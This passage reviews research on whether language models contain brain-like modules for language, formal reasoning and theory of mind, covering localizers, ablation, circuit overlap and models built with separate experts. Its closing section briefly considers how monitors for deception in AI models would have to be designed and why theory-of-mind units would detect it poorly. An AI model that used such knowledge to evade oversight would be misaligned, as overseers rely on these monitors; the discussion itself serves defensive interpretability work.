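where m is the score of the intact model, m_C is its score with only the circuit working normally, and m_0 is its score when every part gets values from the altered prompt. F is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole model and 0 if it contributes nothing. They enlarged each circuit until F reached at least 0.85. This is a stricter requirement than the one in Han and colleagues' study, which showed that the selected neurons matter but not that they are enough to do a task.

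The circuits were small, ranging from 0.71% of a model's connections for subject-verb agreement to 3.00% for questions about colored objects. The median overlap was 15% between two language tasks and 11% between a language task and a functional one. Even in Llama-3-8B, the circuit for simple sums did not overlap especially much with the one for choosing a later year. Every circuit included all of the model's MLPs, which Hanna and colleagues call an "MLP backbone". Excluding the connections shared by all the circuits reduced the median overlap across all tasks only from 11% to 10%.

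Using one task's circuit to do another task showed a clearer division between language and functional tasks. The median F, the share of the model's performance that the circuit recovers, was 0.11 between language tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks. Between the two groups it was only 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which group the circuit came from. A clustering algorithm put all five language tasks together. Building circuits from whole components, or from single positions in the components' outputs, made the division clearer. Still, a circuit for one language task typically recovered only about a ninth of the model's performance on another.

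The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Han and colleagues found their fourfold difference in overlap among the top 0.1% of neurons. At the 5% cut-off, their figures of 14.1% and 10.2% are close to the 15% and 11% that Hanna and colleagues found for language. The units and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a circuit that must do a task almost alone has to include many parts that other tasks also need, so the small specialized core would be a minor part of each circuit.

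### Modules found without labels

Both studies started from tasks the researchers had already grouped. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm for the grouping instead. They gave three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, 7,000 prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding, translation and writing. For each prompt, they recorded each MLP neuron's average response over the prompt's tokens.

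The algorithm divides the neurons and the prompts into matching groups, so that each group of neurons responds strongly to its own group of prompts. It moves one neuron at a time to whichever group most improves the fit, then does the same for the prompts, and repeats until no neuron or prompt changes group. The measure of fit is also higher when the groups are similar in size.

When there were five groups, another language model described the prompts as role-play instructions, short direct questions, non-English text, creative writing, and programming problems. With 20 groups, programming split into narrower subjects such as debugging. A simple classifier using the average activity of 15 groups in the 7B model correctly sorted 82% of held-out prompts into seven categories. It did nearly as well, at 79%, with groups from an ordinary clustering method.

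Yu and colleagues required every neuron to belong to exactly one module and chose the number of modules in advance, so the separation between modules is not itself a finding. The algorithm would divide any model this way, including one whose neurons all served many purposes. It also groups neurons by what they respond to, as a localizer does, and Yu and colleagues did not ablate the modules. The labels are mostly subjects and formats, and none of the five groups resembles a ToM network. The study shows that a model's neurons respond differently to different kinds of text, but it doesn't independently confirm the four domains that Han and colleagues found.

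### Why this search succeeded where localizers did not

Han and colleagues changed almost everything about the earlier MD and ToM experiments at once.

| | Jamaa and colleagues | Tsvilodub and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the language models | 3 to 72 billion | 7 to 72 billion | 24 to 123 billion |
| Units | Residual stream | Residual stream | MLP neurons |
| Material for selecting units | 20 stories, 200 sums | 100 stories of each kind | 204 to 2,664 pairs per task |
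| Ranking | t-value | t-value | Estimated effect on the answer |
| Replacement value | Zero | Zero | Value from the paired problem |
| Tests | Separate benchmarks | Separate benchmarks | Other tasks from the same collection |

Model size is the easiest difference to rule out as the whole explanation. Jamaa and colleagues included four of the six models (Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B), and their localizers still did no better than random selection on average. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no reliable difference in the effect of ablation between small, medium and large models. The largest of the six models also didn't show the sharpest separation. A minimum size may still be necessary, since nobody has run the full set of 46 tasks on models between GPT-2 and Mistral-Small in size.

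Better material explains at most part of the improvement. Tsvilodub and colleagues used ten times as many ToM stories as the earlier studies but kept the residual stream and the t-test, and found only a small average effect. For grammar, Kryvosheieva and colleagues combined the t-test with closely matched pairs of sentences, and the units they selected mattered about six points more than random ones. Matched pairs can therefore work with a t-test, but nobody has tried the combination for reasoning about minds or for hard problems.

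The replacement value explains much of the size of the losses but not the separation, which remained when neurons in Qwen2.5-32B were set to zero. An earlier study could easily have missed a social network, because zeroing the social neurons in that model lowered scores on other social tasks by only 1.5 points, which would be hard to detect on a benchmark with a few hundred questions.

The choice of tests may matter just as much. The localizer studies used other researchers' benchmarks, such as ToMi and MATH, while Han and colleagues tested their neurons on tasks with the same paired design and often the same template. It is unknown whether their social neurons matter for ToMi, or their formal-reasoning neurons for MATH.

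The most likely remaining explanations are the type of unit and the way units are ranked, and nobody has tested these separately for MD or ToM. Residual positions combine the outputs of many blocks, so choosing MLP neurons instead could explain much of the difference. The ranking could also explain it, because a t-value can select units that have no effect on the answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest attribution patching as a next step.

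A single experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could rank the residual positions and MLP neurons of one model, such as Qwen2.5-32B, by both t-value and attribution score. For the t-test, they could compare the social problems with the physical ones that use a similar two-example template. They would then ablate each of the four selections, keeping the share of units and the replacement values the same, and test the model on ToMi and the original tasks. If MLP neurons with high t-values do as well as those with high attribution scores, the earlier localizers failed mainly because they used the residual stream. If attribution scores work for both kinds of unit and t-values work for neither, the localizers failed because of the contrast they used.

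## Models trained to have separate regions or experts

When a localizer finds nothing in an ordinary model, the model may lack the network or the method may have missed it. A model built with a separate module in a known place can serve as a positive control, a test case known to contain what the localizer is meant to detect.

Suppose a researcher thinks a model has a 50% chance of having a ToM network, and the localizer wrongly reports a network in 5% of models that lack one. If the localizer detects 90% of real networks, a negative result lowers the probability from 50% to about 10%. If it detects only 20% of them, the same result lowers the probability only to about 46%. The mixed MD and ToM results that AlKhamissi and colleagues got in ordinary models are hard to interpret without some idea of this detection rate.

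### Four experts with assigned subjects

Some of the same researchers have since built MiCRo, a model with known modules (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*). They started from small pretrained models, mainly Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, and made four copies, called experts, of every transformer block. In every layer, a small network called the router sends each token to one of the four experts. The researchers matched each expert to a brain network. One is the default mode network, which is active when people rest, remember or imagine things.

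| Expert | Brain network | Training problems chosen for it | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Language | None of its own | 0 |
| Logic | Multiple-demand | Mathematics, logic, physics | 1,027 |
| Social | Theory-of-mind | Irony and indirect speech, emotions, beliefs, social situations | 1,028 |
| World | Default mode | Science facts, space and time, cause and effect | 1,000 |

Training had three stages:

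1. The researchers collected step-by-step solutions to the 3,055 problems, most of them written by OpenAI's o1 model. GPT-4o labeled each sentence as language, logic, social or world, and the matching expert learned to predict its tokens. The language expert got its training from sentences in the other experts' problems.
2. They froze the experts and trained the router on the same solutions.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 general examples of instructions and responses, without any labels.

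The routing stayed stable through the third stage, even though nothing in that stage rewarded the model for keeping subjects apart. In the Llama version, the first four layers sent most tokens to the language expert. In later layers, mathematics problems went mainly to the logic expert and texts from an empathy test mainly to the social expert. School word problems used both the logic and the world experts. The router also tended to favor the social expert more for sentences that people had rated as more about mental states.

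This training doesn't always make the experts specialize. In most mixture-of-experts models, each expert has its own copy of the feed-forward part of each block, but all the experts share the same attention. With this design, the experts specialized as intended in Llama-3.2-1B but not in Llama-3.2-3B or SmolLM2-1.7B. Anyone using such a model as a positive control therefore has to check that its experts do different things.

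### What the brain localizers found in the experts

The researchers ran the original language, MD and ToM localizers on the Llama and OLMo versions and counted how many of the top 1% of units were in each expert. If the selection were unrelated to the experts, each expert would contain about a quarter of these units. In both models, the language localizer selected mostly units in the language expert, and the MD localizer mostly units in the logic expert. The ToM localizer did not pick out the social expert. The project's website, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), shows the top 10% of units instead and describes the localizers as recovering the experts, without noting an exception for ToM.

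The MD result supports the method, but it also confirms the earlier worry that the localizer could select a mathematics module instead of an MD network. The localizer found the logic expert even though the researchers had trained that expert on particular subjects, not on hard problems in every subject.

A localizer may also find selective units more easily in MiCRo than in an ordinary model, because an expert fully processes only the tokens that the router sends to it. Suppose the logic expert gets 12 of the 20 tokens in a hard sum and 8 of the 20 in an easy one, and the researchers record its units as zero on all other tokens. A unit with a value of 1 whenever its expert is in use would then average 0.6 on hard sums and 0.4 on easy ones. Every such unit would look selective, even though only the routing differs. An ordinary model doesn't have this effect, because every unit has a value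 for every token.

The failure to find the social expert is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that ten stories per condition are too few, which fits the statistical problems described earlier. But the social expert may also be only weakly specialized for theory of mind. Only 328 of its 1,028 training problems came from theory-of-mind datasets, and the Llama version answered just 59.2% of the ToMi questions correctly. The router may also route stories about beliefs and stories about photographs similarly, since both describe a sequence of events. Tsvilodub and colleagues' localizer, which has 100 stories of each kind, could help distinguish these explanations. If it found the social expert, the most likely reason for the first failure would be too few stories.

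### Effects of removing an expert

Disabling the logic expert greatly reduced scores on mathematics, while disabling the social expert slightly improved them. In the Llama version, disabling the social expert, which the researchers considered least relevant, raised the score from 34.7% to 39.0% on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school word problems. The experts seem to interfere with one another somewhat. All four began as copies of the same pretrained block, so the other three could presumably do some of the logic expert's work, which makes the loss on mathematics more convincing evidence of its role.

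GSM8K is a better test than MATH, the harder collection used in the earlier MD experiments. The intact Llama version solved only 4.6% of the MATH problems, so no ablation could lower its score by more than 4.6 points. Removing the language expert reduced scores on most benchmarks to about chance but had less effect on MATH. The researchers attribute the smaller effect to the formulas in MATH, which the router sends mainly to the logic expert, but the low starting score could explain it just as well.

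The evidence that social reasoning depends on the social expert is much weaker. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the parts of two broad benchmarks, MMLU and BBH, into the four domains. The social group in BBH includes recommending movies and judging whether statements about sports are plausible, neither of which has much to do with beliefs. Scores on this group also fell markedly when the researchers removed the world expert. The social expert is therefore not yet a reliable positive control for ToM, although the logic expert is a fairly well-established module.

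### A sheet of units with similar neighbors

The builders of MiCRo told each expert what to specialize in. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, specified only that units close together should respond alike. Their model, Topo-Omni, is a version of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which takes text, images, video and sound. After each block, a learned matrix maps the residual stream onto a flat sheet of units, and a second matrix maps it back. The researchers joined these sheets into one large sheet and trained the model to reduce

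L = L_task + 20 × L_spatial, where L_spatial = ½ × (1 − corr(r, d))

Here r is the correlation between two units' responses, and d is their closeness, 1/(1 + distance). The outer correlation is taken over many pairs of units in the same neighborhood. Suppose three units are at positions 0, 1 and 4 on a line. The distances between pairs are 1, 3 and 4, so the closeness values are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.2. If the pairs' response correlations are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, they rise linearly with closeness, and L_spatial is zero. If response correlation and closeness were uncorrelated, L_spatial would be 0.5.

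The other term, L_task, kept the model's descriptions of 4,364 videos close to those of the original Qwen model. The training didn't label any unit as serving language, mathematics or beliefs. The researchers then ran localizers adapted from a short brain-scanning test and measured selectivity as d′, which is usually the difference between two average responses divided by their standard deviation. Unlike a t-value, d′ doesn't grow with the number of items. The last column of the table shows how often a random target item would produce a higher response than a random control item, assuming both sets of responses followed bell curves of equal width.

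| Localizer | Target | Control | Selective units | d′ | Target higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Sentences | Non-words | 622 | 1.39 | 84% |
| MD | Mathematics questions | Belief and photograph questions | 586 | 0.54 | 65% |
| ToM | Belief questions | Photograph questions | 598 | 0.15 | 54% |

All three differences are highly significant in tests that treat each unit as a separate observation. But the units all responded to the same items, and training made neighboring units respond alike, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent observations would. The ToM units' responses barely differ between the two kinds of story. When the researchers mapped clusters, no ToM unit passed the 0.001 significance threshold they used for the other localizers, so they relaxed it to 0.05 for ToM.

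The MD contrast compares mathematics with stories rather than hard problems with easy ones. The researchers also list stories as the target condition for language, so a unit that responds to any story would rank high for language and low for MD. The two sets of units would therefore tend to be in different places even in a model without an MD network. The paper calls the cognitive networks spatially distinct but doesn't report how many units they share.

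The researchers also trained a version on the same videos without the spatial term, L_spatial. It had about as many selective units, with about the same selectivity, but they were scattered across the sheet. The spatial training therefore changed where the selective units were but did not create their selectivity. This means the low d′ for ToM probably comes from the original Qwen model, which makes it informative about ordinary models. The two versions also differed much less in clustering for language, MD and ToM than for vision and hearing. The researchers suggest that this is because they trained the sheet on video and sound but gave it these three localizers as text.

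Solid patches are also weaker evidence in Topo-Omni than in a brain, because Topo-Omni is trained so that neighboring units respond alike, whatever they respond to. Even an arbitrary contrast would tend to produce patches if a few units happened to pass it.

The strongest causal evidence from Topo-Omni concerns faces. The researchers subtracted the average response to other categories from the average response to faces, then pushed the top 10% of face-selective units in the direction opposite to this difference. The model almost completely lost the ability to identify faces but could still identify most bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for those other categories left face identification almost intact. Pushing 15% of the face units towards faces made the model report a face in nearly every input.

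A localizer can thus find units that matter selectively for a visual category. However, the paper reports no such interventions on the language, MD or ToM clusters. The same procedure would work on them, and comparing its effects on tasks involving beliefs, photographs and sums would test whether these clusters also matter selectively. Zeroing the units as well would show how much of the damage came from giving the model misleading values.

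### Specialized models and the matching brain areas

Researchers can also test an induced specialization by checking whether it makes a model better at predicting activity in the corresponding part of the brain. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) made six versions of each of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, one version for each of the sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract domains. They either prompted the model to focus on a domain or trained a small set of added weights on text from that domain. Unlike MiCRo's experts, each version is a complete model.

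They used recordings from 62 people in three datasets, two in which people listened to stories and one in which they read passages sentence by sentence. For each brain region, they ranked the six versions by how much better each predicted activity inside the region than outside it, relative to the other versions. Their main measure is

displacement = 3.5 − average rank of the matching version

With six regions, the average rank would be 3.5 by chance and the displacement zero. If the matching version came first in every region, the displacement would be 2.5. One dataset had five brain networks instead of six regions, so its chance rank was 3. In the clearest case, LLaMA-3-8B with prompts and three listeners, every region's matching version came first or second, and the displacement was 1.56.

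Displacement was positive in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significant in 12 of them, but the effect was small. Averaged over all 62 people, displacement ranged from 0.17 to 0.49 depending on the model and method, so the matching version ranked, on average, less than half a place better than chance. The matching version's correlation with the brain recordings was only about 0.001 higher than the other versions'. Specialization hardly changed LLaMA's accuracy over the whole brain in the largest dataset.

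Several controls suggest that the small effect is real. Sourati and colleagues made sets of six versions that differed only in the random details of training, and 14 of the 18 results exceeded the 95th percentile for such sets. Training on pirate English and other unusual styles changed LLaMA's predictions nearly four times as much, but not in the regions expected for the domains. A list of domain words without any instruction was a tougher control, and for Qwen it did at least as well as the full prompt on both story datasets.

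The results also depended on whether the researchers used prompts or extra training to make the model specialize. Prompts consistently improved the match for the spatial version, while extra training left it at chance. The numerical version showed the reverse pattern, at least in the largest dataset.

A prompt changes no weights, so LLaMA must already have contained the information that the social and numerical prompts brought out. The study by Sourati and colleagues shows that a model's processing can shift towards a domain, but not whether the two domains have separate units. It predicted brain activity from combinations of all the units in a layer, and the same units could carry more social information after one prompt and more numerical information after another.

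### How far built-in modules can test a localizer

MiCRo shows that a language model can keep different subjects in different parts with little loss in performance. At 1 billion parameters, the Llama version did about as well on reasoning tests as an ordinary model with the same training. At 3 billion, it scored 45.4% on MMLU and 42.0% on BBH, while the ordinary model scored 48.6% and 44.1%. But MiCRo doesn't show whether ordinary training leads to the same arrangement, because its builders supplied both the compartments and the labels. Han and colleagues provide better evidence on that question, since they found partly separate groups of neurons in models that weren't trained this way.

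The size of the modules also limits what this control can establish. Each MiCRo expert has its own copy of every block, while the most specialized neurons in Han and colleagues' models made up only 0.1% of the total for each task. A localizer that finds a whole expert could still miss a group that small. A failure would be more informative, because if the ToM localizer can't find a large social module used for reasoning about beliefs, it has little chance of finding a small, scattered one.

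A more demanding control would use modules of several sizes in otherwise ordinary models. Researchers could, for example, train models in which only a chosen 5%, 1% or 0.1% of MLP neurons carried information about characters' beliefs, confirm this by ablation, and record the size at which the localizer stopped finding those neurons. For the MD localizer, the chosen neurons would have to help solve hard problems in arithmetic, memory and spatial reasoning. A second model with a module for mathematics alone would show whether the localizer could distinguish a general module from a mathematical one.

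## What a positive or negative result would show about modularity

Researchers who call a brain or a model "modular" may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Units prefer a domain | On new items, they respond more to that domain than to several matched controls | The preference disappears with a better control |
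| Damage stays within a domain | A double dissociation | Ablation impairs matched tasks from other domains just as much |
| Parts work without one another's information | Changing what one part represents never changes another part's output, even when the information would help | The other part's output changes |
| The architecture has separate parts | The design gives each part its own weights | The design treats all units alike |

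The weakest claim is that some units prefer a domain. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) found face-selective units in AlexNet, an image-recognition network, when its weights were random. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* cites earlier reports that random networks can classify images to some extent. Units can therefore prefer a domain before the network has learned anything about it. Researchers could check for this by running the same localizer on a language model before training. If some units already distinguish belief stories from photograph stories, learning to reason about minds can't explain their preference.

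If disabling units impairs only one kind of task, we learn more about what those units do, but this doesn't show that they work in isolation. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made such isolation, which he called informational encapsulation, central to his account of mental modules. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. The person's knowledge apparently doesn't reach the part of the visual system that judges length.

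The human language network is only partly encapsulated. Casto and colleagues note that it responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence, which suggests that world knowledge doesn't constrain its first interpretation. But they also cite evidence that gestures, visual surroundings and world knowledge affect how people process language, and they think information probably flows both into and out of the network. A model could therefore resemble the brain without having encapsulated parts.

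Encapsulation would be surprising in an ordinary transformer, because every block can read whatever earlier blocks added to the residual stream. Han and colleagues found neurons for all four of their domains in the middle and late layers, with only the language neurons also common in early ones. A researcher could test for encapsulation with a sentence like "The cook cut the bread with the knife", where knowledge about knives shows that "with the knife" describes the cutting, not the bread. They would alter the neurons that carry this knowledge and check whether the activity of later grammar neurons also changed. The localizer and attribution-patching studies can't answer this question because they measured losses of accuracy.

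Separate parts in the architecture don't guarantee any of the other properties. The MiCRo models have separate experts, but when the experts shared the same attention, they specialized as intended in only one of three models.

### The argument from convergence

Han and colleagues suggest that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems. They compare it to wings, which evolved separately in birds and bats and so are probably a good solution to the problem of flying. Studying people can't settle the matter. Some people process language mainly in the right hemisphere, and some who lost a hemisphere in early childhood develop nearly normal abilities, so neither the usual side for language nor a second hemisphere is essential. But almost everyone has the same specialized networks, which leaves no one without them for comparison. Language models offer a second kind of intelligent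 system, and the argument from them runs as follows:

1. Models have the same main divisions as the human brain.
2. Models face none of the energy or wiring costs that might have produced those divisions in brains.
3. Models didn't simply pick up the divisions from their training data.
4. The tasks themselves therefore favor a modular organization.

The evidence for shared divisions is strong for language, fairly good for formal and physical reasoning, and weak for social reasoning, where the ablation results were not significant. The pattern is at least consistent across models. When Han and colleagues ranked pairs of tasks by how many neurons they shared, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.70. But all six models are transformers trained on broadly similar text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six unrelated systems would be.

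Networks also divide in ways that brains are not known to. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze trained networks and searched for the weights each task needed. In networks that sorted images into ten categories, they found weights that mattered for only one category. Without the weights specific to airplanes, a network mistook airplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds, but hardly got worse at the other categories. Since researchers can find separate parts for something as narrow as airplanes, finding them for social reasoning is less remarkable. To establish a convincing match with the brain, a study would have to show that the brain's domains divide a model's neurons better than other sensible groupings of the same tasks, such as by answer format.

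The safest premise is that language models have no energy or wiring cost. Neural activity uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy, and giving each kind of task its own neurons keeps most of them quiet at any moment. But an ordinary transformer does the same calculations whether a neuron's value is zero or large. Wiring cost also seems unnecessary for selective units to form, since the version of Topo-Omni trained without the spatial term had about as many of them as the version with it.

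Small recurrent networks, which process input step by step and retain information between steps, provide a more direct test. Researchers trained 256 of them, each with different settings, on 20 simple memory and decision tasks. Penalizing activity, which imitates pressure to save energy, affected the number of specialized clusters much less than did the choice of activation function, which sets a unit's output. Most networks whose units had no upper limit on their output formed more than five clusters. Among networks whose units leveled off at a maximum, about 80% formed only two, the fewest the analysis allowed. Specialization can therefore arise without pressure to save energy, but a design detail can prevent it even when the tasks stay the same.

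The weakest premise is that the model's modularity was not copied from its training data. People wrote that text and had already sorted it by subject, so algebra and jealousy, for example, rarely appear together. Birds and bats evolved flight independently, but language models learn from text written by humans, whose brains researchers then compare them with.

The simplest version of this objection is that the neurons specialize in topics rather than in kinds of reasoning. GPT-2 is some evidence against this, because its neurons didn't form clear groups for the three kinds of reasoning even though it learned from similarly sorted text. But Han and colleagues' controls for the similarity of the prompts did not fully rule it out.

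Csordás and colleagues' results suggest a subtler version. They trained small networks to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The networks learned two adders, although one could have done both sums. This table shows accuracy after the researchers removed all the weights needed for one pair.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b (%) | Accuracy on c + d (%) |
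|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for a + b | 20 | 94 |
| Feedforward | Those for c + d | 92 | 21 |
| Recurrent | Those for a + b | 2 | 100 |
| Recurrent | Those for c + d | 99 | 2 |

This is a clear double dissociation between two sets of weights that do exactly the same thing. In another experiment, networks learned to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves a network than on how similar the operations are. Separate neurons for sums and for stories about people might likewise reflect differences in the tasks' input words and answers.

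That can't be the whole explanation for Han and colleagues' results, because they found that arithmetic problems in digits and in words use the same neurons, although both the questions and the answers look different. But they had no tasks from different domains that used the same words and the same kind of answer. A story could provide such tasks. Suppose Anna sees seven eggs in a basket and leaves, and Ben then adds five. Working out how many eggs are in the basket requires addition, while working out how many Anna thinks there are requires tracking her belief. The answers, 12 and 7, are both numbers.

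Researchers could test whether sorting text by topic causes the separation by training some models on text that keeps sums and beliefs in separate documents and others on text that mixes them in the same stories. If the neurons separated equally well in both groups of models, sorting could not be the cause.

Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that training tends to produce modularity in transformers. To show that the tasks favor it, researchers would also need evidence that more modular models learn faster or perform better. MiCRo's built-in experts did not clearly improve performance. Han and colleagues leave the relationship between modularity and performance to future work.

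### Interference as a possible cause

If modularity doesn't save a model energy, there must be another reason for it. Han and colleagues propose that it keeps different computations from interfering with one another. To predict the last words of a detective novel, a model may have to narrow down the suspects by logic, work out their motives and judge whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons represented all of this at once, the signals could mix. Interference can also occur during learning, when an update that improves one ability damages another.

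An example with a single weight, w, shows how the learning problem arises. Suppose one task has an error of (w − 2)² and another has an error of w², so they work best with weights of 2 and 0. If w is 1, both errors are 1. One training step on the first task, with a step size of 0.25, gives

w = 1 − 0.25 × 2 × (1 − 2) = 1.5

The first task's error falls to 0.25, but the second's rises to 2.25. If each task had its own weight, both errors could reach zero. But if both tasks needed the same value, sharing would help, because practice on either one would improve both. The explanation therefore predicts separate neurons only where tasks need different weights, and those divisions may not match the domains neuroscientists distinguish.

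Image-recognition networks provide some of the best evidence for this account. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, asked whether separating faces from objects is a good design. According to *A tale of two lexica*, a network trained on faces was worse at categorizing objects than one trained on objects, and vice versa, so the two tasks need different features. Networks trained on both tasks split into two parts. MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* reports that the early stages remained general and only the final ones were dedicated to faces. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, said that the brain has a separate face system "because that is what an optimized solution looks like." *A tale of two lexica* draws a similar conclusion about two brain areas that process words.

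The recurrent networks partly support the explanation. In one of them, removing a group of units ruined a decision task that depended on one of two sources of information, and removing another group ruined the corresponding task for the other source. Removing a third group impaired every decision task. The network thus used separate units for the steps that differed between tasks and the same units for the step they had in common. However, networks that formed almost no clusters also learned all 20 tasks, so any interference did not prevent learning.

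Training a network on one task after another should make interference between tasks worse. When researchers trained a network this way while protecting the weights that mattered for earlier tasks, most units ended up being used for both decision tasks. This shows that a network can retain old abilities without separate units for each task, though the protection may have removed the need for them.

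Separation can also arise where interference is an unlikely cause. When Csordás and colleagues presented the two addition problems one at a time, so that a recurrent network did not have to solve both at once, it still learned two adders. They suspect that networks have difficulty learning to route different inputs to the same place. In another experiment, a network learned to recognize handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. Only the first layer needed to change between tasks, but the network mostly used new weights in the later layers too, until it ran out of free ones. Some of the separation in large language models might likewise exist because the models have spare capacity.

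Sorting by topic further complicates the explanation. Under the superposition hypothesis, features that rarely occur together can share neurons with little interference. If sums and beliefs seldom appear in the same text, keeping them apart would do little to help a model process it, so interference during learning would have to cause most of the separation. Researchers could look for that interference by saving copies of a model throughout training. If the explanation is right, updates from one domain should harm performance in another early on, and the harm should shrink as their neurons separate. If the neurons separate without earlier harm, spare capacity or sorting by topic is a better explanation.

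### Reasoning without the brain's organization

A model might also reason well with an organization very different from the brain's. The recurrent networks without clusters are a simple example, though their tasks were far easier than those of language models. Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that language serves as a model's input and output, and increasingly as its internal representation. A model that reasons by writing out its steps depends on language throughout, unlike people with severe aphasia, who can still do algebra and reason about other minds.

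Xie and Alanwar think that models should become more like the brain by using language mainly for input and output. They cite models that reason in images or internal vectors and outperform written reasoning on several tasks. But models can perform well with either arrangement, which suggests that both can work. Casto and colleagues say that the closest parallel to the brain's architecture is a language model with added components, such as a vision model or a logic prover. They also think that models trained only on text can develop brain-like specialization on their own.

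If a model is divided differently from the brain, a localizer based on the brain's divisions will miss the model's own. The false-belief studies suggest that a model might have a single mechanism for anything that may be out of date, including beliefs, photographs and copied lists. Neuroscientists would not have designed a localizer for that category, because the human ToM network responds differently to beliefs and photographs.

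### Explaining a failure to find a network

A localizer can fail to find a network for at least five reasons, each with a different test.

| Explanation | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | It scores near chance before ablation, and the same method finds the network in a more capable model |
| The contrast is wrong | Another contrast, or ranking by effect on the answer, finds the network in the same kind of unit |
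| The units are wrong | The same contrast finds the network in another kind of unit, such as MLP neurons |
| The function is distributed | No small set of units matters, but removing certain directions impairs this ability and spares matched ones |
| There is no such network | Anything that impairs this ability impairs matched abilities too, whatever the contrast or unit |

Researchers should check the model's ability first, because this check requires no ablation. They can then vary the contrast and the type of unit separately, which Han and colleagues did not do.

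Even MLP neurons may be the wrong thing to examine. Csordás and colleagues compare units to wires, because two functions can send signals through the same unit while using different weights to compute them. Removing that unit would impair both functions, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that nothing in the network was specific to either. Finding that the functions use separate weights, even though they share a unit, would reveal the mistake.

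The last two explanations in the table are easy to confuse because neither leads to a small set of selective units, but they differ in what happens to other abilities. When Steele and colleagues removed the belief directions from OLMo-2-7B, the model could no longer answer questions about beliefs. If it could still answer similar questions about paintings and memories, the ability it lost would be specialized but distributed; if not, that ability would depend on shared machinery. Their companion study makes shared machinery more likely, since it found the same kind of mechanism in both cases.

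Tsvilodub and colleagues' results for entity tracking also suggest shared mechanisms, but the study examined only the residual stream, so the type of unit could still explain them.

A multiple-demand (MD) network serves many subjects, so finding one in a language model would show that arithmetic, memory and spatial reasoning share a resource. If there isn't one, the model could be more modular than the brain, with separate units for hard problems in each subject. Csordás and colleagues found a hint of this in networks trained on mathematics. When they kept only the weights a network needed for easy problems of one type, such as differentiation or sorting numbers, it did worse on hard problems of the same type. Some weights were therefore needed only for hard problems, but they didn't test whether different types of problem shared those weights.

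### Editing, monitoring and removing capabilities

Removing a capability is the most demanding use of these results because it requires a large loss in one domain and almost none elsewhere. No result so far comes close to this for social reasoning. When Han and colleagues zeroed the neurons for one social task in Qwen2.5-32B, a model that had answered 80% of the questions on the other social tasks correctly would, on average, still have answered more than 78% correctly. Zeroing more neurons causes larger losses, but also harms other domains.

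A capability is even harder to remove when the network has duplicate machinery for it. In the experiment with two adders, a researcher who tested only a + b would have thought that the network could no longer add, even though it still solved c + d almost perfectly. Similarly, a language model might fail questions about beliefs in short stories but answer them in a long conversation or in another language. Researchers who claim to have removed a capability should test it in formats they didn't use to choose the units, and check whether a little more training restores it.

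Editing is more promising, because small side effects may be acceptable. If two abilities use different weights, an engineer can retrain one without overwriting the other. Han and colleagues found that ablating the neurons most important to one domain caused small losses in others. This suggests that these neurons overlap little enough to make editing worth trying, especially for language and formal reasoning. But they did not retrain the neurons, and Csordás and colleagues warn that the partial separation they found between addition and multiplication may be too weak to prevent interference. An engineer could test this by updating only the neurons selected for arithmetic, then comparing the gain in arithmetic and the losses elsewhere with those from updating an equal number of random neurons.

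Monitoring requires the least modularity, because a monitor only has to read a signal, and the units that carry it can do other things as well. The signal must still be reliable and specific enough to be useful. Topo-Omni's ToM units would be too unreliable, since they barely distinguished belief questions from photograph questions. Even perfect ToM units would be poor at detecting deception, because honest tasks, such as a tutor working out what a student has misunderstood, also require reasoning about beliefs. A deception monitor would need a contrast between deceptive and honest answers about the same beliefs. It would also have to cover more than the ToM units, since other parts of an ordinary transformer can use the same information.

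Engineers who need to be able to switch off a capability may do better to build a separate part for it from the start, as in MiCRo, than to search for one afterwards. They would still have to confirm by ablation that the capability is in that part, which remains uncertain for MiCRo's social expert.
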